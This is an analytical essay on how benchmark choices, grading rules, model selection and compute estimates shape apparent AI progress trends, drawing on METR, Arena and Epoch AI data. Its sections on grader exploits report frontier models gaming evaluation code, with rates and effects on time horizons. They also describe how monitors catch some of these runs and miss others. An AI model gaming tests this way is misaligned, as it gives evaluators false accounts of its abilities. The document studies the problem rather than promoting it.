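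The main reply came from Du and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They graded models at many points during training on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, using accuracy and two continuous scores. The first was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. If it gives the correct option 70% and the others 10% each, its score is 0.12. The Brier score can therefore improve as a model becomes more confident in the correct option, even when its accuracy doesn't change.

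All three scores still stayed flat until the model's pre-training loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain level, and then improved, so changing the score did not remove the threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also finds that continuous scores smooth some jumps but not others.

Even a real tipping point on one benchmark is weak evidence that AI progress has sped up. Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, not release date, and models would still pass the tipping point if loss fell steadily over time. Plotting a continuous score beside the pass rate can show whether a jump comes from the grading rule. But this requires a model's probabilities, which, as Hugging Face points out, developers of closed models do not always provide.

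### Runs that exploit the grader

Models sometimes pass a task without doing the intended work. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test or by using a strategy not allowed in the task. To find these runs, METR searches for keywords, uses AI models to screen the transcripts, and adds suspicious runs that staff notice. Several people then review the flagged runs, and METR scores confirmed exploits as failures.

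An evaluator could also count these runs as successes or exclude them. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, with four legitimate successes, two legitimate failures and four exploits. Its success rate is 40% if the exploits count as failures, 80% if they count as successes and 67% if they are excluded. Excluding them inflates the score if the model mostly exploits the grader when it would otherwise fail, even though this choice may look neutral.

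For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR screened 385 runs with a monitor based on GPT-5. The monitor flagged 27, and reviewers confirmed 14 of them as exploits. Counting those 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, as failures cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5's horizon under the same rule was 2 hours 17 minutes. The newer model's horizon was therefore about 20% longer, but it would have appeared 66% longer if METR had counted exploits as successes for the newer model and as failures for GPT-5.

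METR (2026) found a far larger gap when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when exploits counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding the exploits gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

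Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item that relays an observer's post, reports horizons of 5.7 and 13 hours for GPT-5.4.

| Model and date of METR's estimate | Exploits fail | Exploits pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2.75 hours | 3.8 hours | 0.5 doublings |
| GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 1.2 doublings |
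| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 4.5 doublings |

The grading rule can change how models rank. When exploits count as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.4 would be well behind Opus 4.6's 12 hours under METR's rule, but slightly ahead if its exploits counted as successes.

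The grading rule affects the slope even more. If exploits count as failures, the horizon doubles about twice in the seven months between the first and last estimates in the table, or once every three and a half months. If they count as successes, it doubles more than six times, or about every five weeks. These rates are only illustrative, because METR used its original suite for the first model and the enlarged one for the last, and neither suite can measure 270 hours reliably.

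### How a fixed grader can drift

An automatic grader can distort a trend even if nobody edits it. Suppose a model honestly succeeds in a share s of its runs and exploits the grader in a share e of the remaining runs. A grader that can't recognise exploits records a success rate of

s + (1 − s)e

If s stays at 40% while e rises from zero to 5% and then 20% over three generations of models, the recorded rate goes from 40% to 43% to 52%. The chart shows a steepening rise even though honest performance has not changed. Rerunning the same grader on the old outputs would not reveal the error. The written rule is the same, but it is a looser test of whether newer models did the work.

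There is some evidence that e has risen. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports an impression that o3 exploited graders substantially more often than earlier models, though METR had not measured the rates for all of them. In 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate.

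How often a model exploits the grader also depends heavily on the tasks. An early version of o3 did so in 0.7% of its HCAST runs but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies about 30% of runs. METR thinks RE-Bench may have been more vulnerable because models can see more about how its tasks are graded, though harder tasks or different scaffolds could also explain the gap. RE-Bench tasks are among the longest in METR's suite, so counting a few exploits there as successes could greatly extend a strong model's time horizon. This problem seems to affect the human times much less, since METR knew of only one comparable exploit by the people it timed.

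METR's rule prevents most of this inflation, but it can also hide progress. A model may exploit the grader on a task it could have solved honestly, and the run still counts as a failure. If newer models do this more often, their measured horizons fall further below what they could achieve by following the rules. A horizon measured under this rule therefore reflects both a model's skill and its tendency to follow instructions.

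### When the judge is replaced

To apply the same rule to every model, evaluators must also detect exploits equally well in each one. METR monitored o3's HCAST runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a setup it described as crude. By November 2025 it had a GPT-5-based monitor that caught 95% of the known exploits in a collection of earlier cases.

A monitor that catches more exploits can flatten a trend in scores. Suppose that 10% of every model's runs are exploits that the automatic grader would pass. A monitor that catches 60% of them leaves four percentage points of false success in the score, while one that catches 95% leaves half a percentage point. If an evaluator uses the better monitor only for new models, the new models' scores drop by 3.5 points relative to the old models' scores. Human review prevents a different error, since without it METR would also have failed the 13 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max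 that its monitor had flagged wrongly.

METR used both the older monitor and a search for unusually high scores to check a set of RE-Bench runs by an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together the two methods found five exploits, of which the monitor missed one and the search missed two. METR concluded that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of cheating.

The same problem arises when an evaluator uses an AI model to grade written answers and later replaces it with a newer one. If the new grader is stricter or more lenient, scores change even though the answers are the same. The evaluator can measure this effect by having both graders score the same sample of answers from older and newer models. Using only older answers might miss an important difference, because the graders may disagree most about the longer or more complex answers of newer models.

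### Passing tests and satisfying people

Automatic tests can also accept honest work that a person would reject. SWE-bench Verified grades a model's change to a real software project by whether it passes a set of tests. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes by recent AI agents. METR adds that more elicitation or human feedback might improve the result, so the figure isn't a fixed limit on what the agents can do.

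This does not show whether the trend on SWE-bench Verified is too steep. Suppose the share of tasks passing the tests rises from 40% to 80%.

| Share of passing work that people accept | Accepted work, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| 50%, then 50% | 20%, then 40% |
| 25%, then 50% | 10%, then 40% |
| 75%, then 50% | 30%, then 40% |

In the first row, accepted work doubles, as the test score does. In the second row it quadruples, so the automatic score understates progress, and in the third row it rises by only one-third. Maintainers would have to judge the work of several generations of models under the same conditions to show which row is closest to the truth. An overall acceptance rate for recent agents can't show this.

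In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa gives one reason to worry about the third row. Developers train models on tasks that a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark would need tasks more realistic than those, which are hard to create. This is a reason to measure the gap over time, but it doesn't show that the gap has grown, because training could improve both kinds of score equally.

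Human reviewers' standards can drift too. METR's researchers score some of its newer judgment-heavy tasks, and their idea of a useful result may change as models improve. Mixing older submissions into each new batch, without telling reviewers which model produced them, would show whether their standards had changed.

### Faulty tasks and wrong answer keys

Errors in an answer key usually lower every model's score. If a share f of the answers in the key are wrong and a model never matches them, a model that knows a share s of the true answers scores (1 − f)s. At MMLU's error rate of about 6.5%, a model that knows 50% of the answers would score about 47%, and one that knows 99% would score just under 93%. High-scoring models lose the most points, but on a logarithmic axis every model's score shifts down by the same amount.

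Correcting the answer key partway through a series of tests creates a false gain. If two models both answer 90% of the questions correctly, the older one could score 84% with the old key and the newer one 90% with the corrected key. Regrading the older model's saved answers with the corrected key removes the difference.

METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent lacked. Removing those tasks raised the final model's time horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same percentage, so the faulty tasks had lowered both estimates without changing how the models compared.

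This balance may not last as models approach the suite's ceiling. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matches the best result of any agent on each task. It was about 10 hours with the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks, a rise of 56%. Both horizons are too long, because the best results include lucky runs and possibly exploits. Still, the calculation suggests that faulty tasks lower the measured horizons of the strongest models most, which would make progress seem to slow near the top of the suite. If faults keep every model's success rate below 98%, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

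Checking only failed runs for faults is biased, as METR acknowledges, because it finds errors that lower scores and misses those that raise them. Loopholes tend to favour newer models if those models exploit graders more often. When METR repaired tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, it fixed loopholes as well as unclear descriptions, and these repairs can move scores in opposite directions.

Errors in an answer key can also favour newer models if those models have memorised the key from their training data. An evaluator can check for this by grading the faulty questions separately, since a model that knows the subject but hasn't memorised the key should disagree with the key on most of them.

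## When the set of models changes

A trend can also change when the set of models on the chart changes, even if the tasks, budget, scaffold and grading rule are the same for every model. A bridge run doesn't reveal this problem, because rerunning the models on the chart gives no information about the ones missing from it.

### Which models a chart includes

| Models on the chart | Question the trend answers |
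|---|---|
| All releases | How much better is a typical new model than a typical old one? |
| Record-holders only | How fast does the best result so far rise? |
| Public models only | How fast do the models that people can use improve? |
| Models an evaluator had time to test | How much better are the newer tested models than the older ones? |

Suppose developers release four large models in one year, each with a time horizon of 60 minutes. The next year they release four large models with horizons of 240 minutes and 12 small, cheap models with horizons of 30 minutes. The best horizon has quadrupled, but the geometric mean for all releases has fallen from 60 minutes to about 50. Both results are correct, but a buyer of cheap models needs a different chart from someone assessing the risks of the strongest models.

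METR's trend line covers public frontier models that METR has had time to test. Readers can treat it as a chart of the best AI in existence only if METR tests the best public models and developers don't have much better unreleased ones.

### Why testing more models raises the record

Suppose AI makes no progress, and every new model's measured score is a random draw from the same normal distribution. The best of several scores will still tend to be above the mean, and the expected gap grows with the number of models.

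| Models tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 80 | 2.43 |

If an evaluator tests five models one year and 20 the next, the best score should rise by about 0.7 standard deviations, even if both years' scores come from the same normal distribution. Under the same assumption, an evaluator who tests five new models every year and plots the best score so far should also see a rise, from 1.16 standard deviations above the mean after one year to 1.54 after two and 1.87 after four. If that evaluator plotted each year's best score instead, the chart would stay level, apart from chance.

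The effect on time horizons is modest if models of the same age have similar scores. Suppose their measured horizons have a standard deviation of half a doubling. Testing 20 models instead of five then adds 0.35 doublings to the best horizon. If capability doubles every seven months, it gains 1.71 doublings in a year. If the number of models tested also grows from five to 20 that year, the measured gain is about 2.07 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 5.8 months. Over six years, the same increase in testing would shorten the measured doubling time only to 6.8 months. To keep it near 5.8 months, the evaluator would have to keep quadrupling the number of models each year, and each increase adds less, with the step from 20 models to 80 adding 0.28 doublings.

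Fast progress also limits the effect more directly. When each generation is much better than the last, only the few newest models could set the record, so testing additional older models doesn't raise it.

Measurement error adds a second bias, because the model with the top score is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose the half-doubling spread combines a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings in true ability with one of 0.3 in independent measurement error (0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5²). On average, luck then accounts for 0.3²/0.5², or 36%, of the winner's lead over the mean, which is 0.21 doublings for the best of five models and 0.34 for the best of 20. Testing 20 models instead of five therefore raises the record by 0.35 doublings, of which 0.13 are luck. Retesting the winner and using only the new result removes the contribution from luck.

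The other 0.22 doublings come from finding a better model. If developers released only five models in the first year and 20 in the second, the best model available to users really is better, even though the typical one hasn't improved. If developers released 20 in both years and the evaluator tested only five of the first year's, this part of the rise is spurious too.

A measurement error can help a model set a record only if the error differs between models. The models on METR's chart are tested on the same task suite, so they share some of their error, and the bias from selecting record-setters should be smaller than their wide intervals suggest. In a training-compute series, one large overestimate can keep a model at the record for a long time.

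### How often developers release models

Suppose the horizon of a developer's best internal model doubles every seven months, and the developer releases the current version once a year. The newest public model is then six months old on average. If the developer switches to quarterly releases, the average age falls to a month and a half. Users gain 4.5 months of progress, or 0.64 doublings, without any change in the pace of research. A chart of the best model available each month would steepen during the switch and then return to its old slope.

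METR's chart avoids this effect by plotting each model at its release date, so the yearly and quarterly releases all lie on the same line. But a least-squares fit weights every model equally, so periods with more releases have more influence on the line. If progress speeds up just as releases become more frequent, the slope of a single line through all the points will be weighted towards the recent rate.

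Several versions of one model are also weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Some leaderboards even list different settings of one model as separate entries. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* listed claude-opus-5.5-high and claude-opus-5.5-max as additions, which gives one model two chances at the top score.

### The models METR skips

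As of its 8 May 2026 update, METR had not published horizons for three recent models: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The main reason is limited staff time, but some models also take extra work. For an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's software. For an open-weight model, it has to find a company that runs the model correctly and agrees not to keep test data.

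*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR adds models only when they seem likely to advance the frontier, which would help produce a neat upward line. But METR's record shows that in 2025 it added DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models and gpt-oss-120b, none of which was near the best closed models of the time. METR also sometimes tests models to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

How an evaluator chooses models matters more than how many it skips. If METR picks a model because its developer has a good reputation, the measured horizon can still turn out long or short. But choosing the top scorers after seeing the results favors models whose scores were high partly by luck. METR's stated policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the result, whether the horizon is long or short.

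METR's chart could still be biased because it includes only results METR can stand behind. The strongest models may be the hardest to measure, as the 16-hour limit of METR's earlier suite suggests. If so, they are also the most likely to be missing from the chart, and the trend will look too shallow near its end.

A gap at the end of the chart can also look like a pause in progress. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, about a month after the model's release. A late result doesn't change where the model appears on the chart, but its newest part may be incomplete for months. Other charts can have the same gaps, such as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which takes its figures directly from METR. The Epoch Capabilities Index is less affected, because a model without a METR horizon can still qualify through other benchmarks.

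### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The published scores put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

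*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants before choosing one to publish. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. This is the record-holder effect within one company, because the public sees only the highest-scoring variant.

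Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, to measure the effect of luck. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can benefit from the noise by publishing only the higher score. Intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11. Publishing the better of two identical copies would then add six points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 22.

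The two sides disagree about how large the gain is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the size of the gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, which is true of both figures. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

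New votes reduce the error from a lucky early score. If the first 2,000 votes put a model ten points too high, another 2,000 unbiased votes cut the error to about five points, and 18,000 cut it to about one. The bias therefore matters most in the first weeks after a release, when a new record gets the most attention.

Extra votes don't help if the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real. Choosing the better version is ordinary product development, as Arena points out, and that version's score is fair if the developer releases it. Meta did not release the version of Llama 4 Maverick that was ranked. According to Arena's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that version was customized "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added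 the downloadable version as a separate entry.

Private testing on LMArena is extensive, but it affects the slope of a trend only if it becomes more or less common. An early version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* counted just over 90 evaluated models. LMArena's later *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 400 public models and over 300 pre-release tests. Neither gives the number of private tests by year, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much private tests contributed to the rise in top scores.

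### Unequal attention from voters

Arena also showed some developers' models to voters far more often than others. The highest daily share of contests for any one model was 34% at Google and OpenAI, compared with 3.3% at Reka, a smaller company. According to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. But even after reweighting, a model with a tenth as many contests has a standard error about three times as large, so its score is more likely to end up unusually high or low.

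More contests also give developers more user prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested each against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. An AI model picked the better answer to each prompt. With more Arena data, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while scores on MMLU fell slightly. Arena answers that ArenaHard contains no human votes, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Still, it shows that the data help with similar prompts without improving the model more generally.

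Both parties have an interest in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every variant and capping private tests, for example at three per developer. Arena adopted neither recommendation in its April 2026 policy, which still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. But Arena now marks a previously tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It had first planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten variants at once. Arena also removes a model that stays publicly accessible for less than 30 days after launch.

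### Models that nobody can retest

Evaluators can't run new tests on withdrawn models, so those models keep their scores from old conditions. GPT-3, for example, kept its old score when METR re-estimated 14 other models on its enlarged suite. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because anyone with a copy can run them years later. An evaluator could remeasure a whole series of them whenever the test changes, though the result would describe only open-weight models.

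A model can drop out of Arena even while its developer still offers it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Removal affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Arena has since started keeping a public list of retired models.

Retiring a model can affect the rankings of the others because users' prompts change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated such a shift with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. If votes cover both kinds equally, B wins 55% of the contests and leads by 35 points. If D retires while users ask only for the first kind, B's lead stays at 382 points, the gap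 that corresponds to a 90% win rate. In the full simulation, retiring D halfway through also changed the ranking of the three remaining models, because their old results against D still counted.

Retired models keep their old scores while the prompts change, which can distort the trend. Progress looks too slow if those models would do worse on today's prompts, because their frozen scores are too high, and too fast if they would do better. In the extreme case, no chain of shared opponents links the old and new models, so the votes aren't enough to place both groups on one scale.

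### Uneven coverage of old and new models

A series can't avoid these problems by keeping the same models for years, as it might keep the same tasks, because a model with fixed weights doesn't improve after release. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar pattern in what developers charge for access to their models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year, but the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), because new models offered more capability at similar prices.

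Zhu's data also contain a clear case of a trend that changed with the list of models. Prices up to July 2026 came from archived web pages, but August's came from live pages that covered a different selection of models. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Including August raised the estimated price decline from about 40% a year to 52%, even though the median change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both months. Zhu included August in the first version of the paper and removed it from the main result in November.

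Zhu estimated capability by fitting an item response model to 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The estimates were less certain for the weakest models than for the strongest, with a median standard error of 0.187 for the weakest fifth and 0.084 for the strongest fifth. Zhu had expected the reverse because many benchmarks are saturated. The median standard error was also higher for models released in 2024 (0.197) than for those released in 2026 (0.097).

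Differences in how many benchmarks each model is tested on explain most of this pattern. Developers and leaderboards test the leading models on many benchmarks and other models on fewer. Adding the number of scores per model to Zhu's regression raised the share of variation in standard errors it explained from 13% to 69%. Halving a standard error takes roughly four times as much information, so the old models would need many more tests to be measured as precisely as the leading ones.

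Noise in the older scores can make a line through the record-holders too shallow, though it doesn't bias a line through all the models. Suppose ten models compete for the record in each year and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 on Zhu's scale. With the typical errors for 2024 and 2026, luck would raise the 2024 record by about 0.17 and the 2026 record by about 0.05, so the measured gain would be 0.12 too small. This is probably an upper limit, since record-holders get more tests than typical models of their year.

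### Models that developers keep internal

Public charts lag behind the best models inside AI companies. The public trend has the same slope as the internal one if this delay stays constant, but a different slope if the delay changes.

Suppose the best internal horizon doubles every six months, and the delay before release shrinks from nine months to three over two years. The internal horizon doubles four times in that period, while the public horizon gains an extra six months of progress and doubles five times, or once every 4.8 months. If the delay instead grows from three months to nine, the public horizon doubles only three times, or once every eight months. In general, the public growth rate equals the internal rate multiplied by 1 − d, where d is the number of months the delay grows per month.

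A shrinking delay can speed up the public trend only for a while, because the delay can't fall below zero. A growing delay can slow the trend indefinitely, and a developer might never release its strongest model. The public trend still correctly measures what people can use, but not how fast developers are advancing, which matters most to someone worried about AI that speeds up AI research.

Outsiders have little data to correct for this. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models. Earlier that month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more access to one company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. The assessment concerns how much AI speeds up research at the company and does not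 measure the delay before release. If developers published the date when staff first used each model, analysts could plot capability against that date and see how the delay had changed, without learning how the models work.

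## Trends in training compute

Training compute avoids several of the problems that affect test scores. The number of operations has no ceiling, doesn't depend on a grading rule, and stays the same after a developer withdraws a model. But analysts still have to choose which models to include and which operations to count. Leading developers have also stopped publishing the details, so analysts have to guess many of the newest totals. These choices and guesses can change the apparent trend in compute, much as changing the tasks can change the trend in test scores.

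### How analysts count operations

If a developer publishes a language model's size and the amount of text used to train it, the calculation is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI lists the total as 3.1 × 10²³.

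A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 90 days, each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. The total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If an analyst has to guess the number of chips, the length of the run and the share of capacity used, and each guess is 1.5 times the true value, the estimate is about 3.4 times the true total.

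Estimates of training compute also depend on the assumed number format. Most recent chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so an analyst who assumes 8-bit training when the developer used 16-bit will count about twice as many operations for the same chips and time.

When a developer doesn't publish the information needed to calculate training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the model's price, its speed or the company's spending. Inferring compute from test scores is riskier, because analysts have to assume how efficiently the developer used the compute. They can't then use the estimate to tell whether efficiency has changed.

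Analysts can leave a model out of the data when its developer doesn't disclose its training compute. Epoch AI's model counts include only publicly announced notable models whose compute it can estimate. If the largest developers stop disclosing compute while smaller ones continue, a series limited to published figures can flatten even though the largest runs keep growing. Filling the gap with guesses avoids this, but it makes the newest points on the chart the least reliable.

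### The 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

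OpenAI's chart of training compute showed about 15 models. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's selection rule, which required results to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for their time and come with enough information to estimate that compute. OpenAI did not try to include every large training run.

With so few models, the estimate for one of them can change the result a lot. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, only about 1,400 times its figure for AlexNet. The table gives the doubling time from AlexNet to several later models, using only the two endpoints in each case.

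| Last model | Source of estimates | Growth since AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | OpenAI | 300,000-fold | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Epoch AI | 1,400-fold | 5.8 months |
| GNMT, Google's translation system (September 2016) | Epoch AI | 14,000-fold | 3.5 months |
| ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition model (May 2018) | Epoch AI | 19,000-fold | 4.7 months |

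Two estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of more than 200, possibly because they count different things. Most of that compute went into simulating games to generate training data, so an estimate that leaves out those games would be much lower. The same issue now applies to reasoning models, which generate many attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning. An analyst who counted this compute for new models but not for old ones would make growth look faster than it was.

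### Did growth stop in 2018?

*AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) added the largest later experiments to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. The doubling time would therefore have risen from about 3.6 months to more than three years.

Much of this apparent halt depends on the compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, and GPT-3, released 31 months later, used only about twice as much. By Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used almost 480 times as much. That is nearly nine doublings, or one every 3.5 months, which is about as fast as the growth OpenAI had reported.

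The trend is steadier without AlphaGo Zero. On Epoch AI's figures, compute doubled every 4.7 months from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 and every 4.8 months from ResNeXt-101 to GPT-3. In Epoch AI's list, no model clearly exceeded GPT-3's compute until September 2021, when Google's FLAN used more than six times as much. Charts of record-holders often have flat stretches like this, and a trend that ends in one will look too slow.

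Lyzhov was still right that OpenAI's trend had not continued. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero's 1.4 × 10²³ operations, the largest run of March 2023 would have used about 8 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵, about 4,000 times less.

### Larger datasets and slower growth

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used a much larger set of models and divided the history into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months. It then doubled about every six months as deep learning spread. Starting in late 2015, a separate group of large-scale models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as typical models.

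Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 update, reports that the earlier paper had compute estimates for 98 notable models from 2010 to 2022. The training compute of these models grew 4.4-fold a year, doubling every 5.6 months. Starting in 2012, as OpenAI did, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, so the choice of first year does not explain why OpenAI's result differs.

Training compute for the large-scale models grew much more slowly, by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2016 to 2022, or one doubling every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for a two-year window. Whether a model qualified therefore depended partly on how many small models were in the dataset.

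By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 estimates of training compute and had adopted a simpler definition, which counted a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Under this definition, compute for frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. The same data gave 3.7-fold a year under the old definition. The change of definition alone shortened the estimated doubling time from 6.4 months to 5.0.

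The rule for which models count as notable can also affect the slope. A model qualified for the 2024 dataset if it had more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognized benchmark, was historically important or was widely used. Papers take years to collect 1,000 citations, so new models qualify mainly in the other ways, which may favour large commercial models. Epoch AI now also treats a model as notable if it cost more than $1 million to develop. Hardly any small models and few early ones meet this criterion, so on its own it would tend to steepen the trend.

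The following table converts each study's growth rate into a doubling time.

| Study | Models included | Number | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | Well-known results with high compute | About 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov (2021) | Largest known runs | A few | 2018–2021 | Over 36 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Notable models | 98 | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months |
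| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Large-scale models | Part of the 98 | 2016–2022 | 10 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Notable models | 333 | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Top ten at release | Part of the 333 | 2010–2024 | 5.0 months |

Epoch AI's latest figures are close to its earlier ones. It estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which again gives a doubling time of 5.6 months. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates fivefold growth a year (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), or one doubling every 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0).

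Limiting a chart to language models can make growth in training compute look faster, because language models started far behind the largest models in other fields. OpenAI's first GPT model, from June 2018, used almost 500 times less compute than ResNeXt-101 from the month before. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. But growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 caught up with the largest models in other fields. Extending the 9.5-fold trend would mean assuming that this catch-up growth would continue.

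A single developer's flagship models are an even less reliable guide to growth in training compute. The estimate for OpenAI's main GPT models is 10.9-fold a year, but the 90% interval is wide, from 4.0 to 62.6, because it is based on only five models. The estimate for all of OpenAI's top models is 5.3-fold a year.

### Outliers and breakpoints

Epoch AI also tested whether growth in the training compute of frontier models had changed over time. It fitted a single exponential, a trend whose slope could change once, and a trend that could also jump at the break. The fitting procedure set the date of the break, which was in 2018 each time. Epoch AI ran each fit with and without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, because their estimated compute was far above that of other models of their time. The table gives the latest growth rate from each fit.

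| Fitted trend | With the two AlphaGo models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential since 2010 | 5.3-fold a year (5.0 months) | 5.3-fold (5.0 months) |
| Slope changes in 2018 | 3.3-fold (6.9 months) | 4.2-fold (5.8 months) |
| Slope changes with a jump in 2018 | 4.4-fold (5.7 months) | 4.8-fold (5.3 months) |

Two unusual models did not visibly change the trend over 14 years, but they considerably changed the estimate for the last six. They raised the trend line just before the break, so growth seemed faster before it and slower afterwards.

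There is good evidence of some slowdown, since a trend with a break beat a single exponential in all 1,000 random resamplings. But the data did not clearly favour either kind of break, and the break could have come anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that developers could at first increase training compute quickly by using capacity they had neglected, but needed large dedicated clusters once runs passed about 10²² operations.

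Estimates of growth in training compute are very uncertain over shorter periods. For notable models since February 2022, the best estimate was 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. The low end implies a doubling time of more than 20 months, and the high end less than four.

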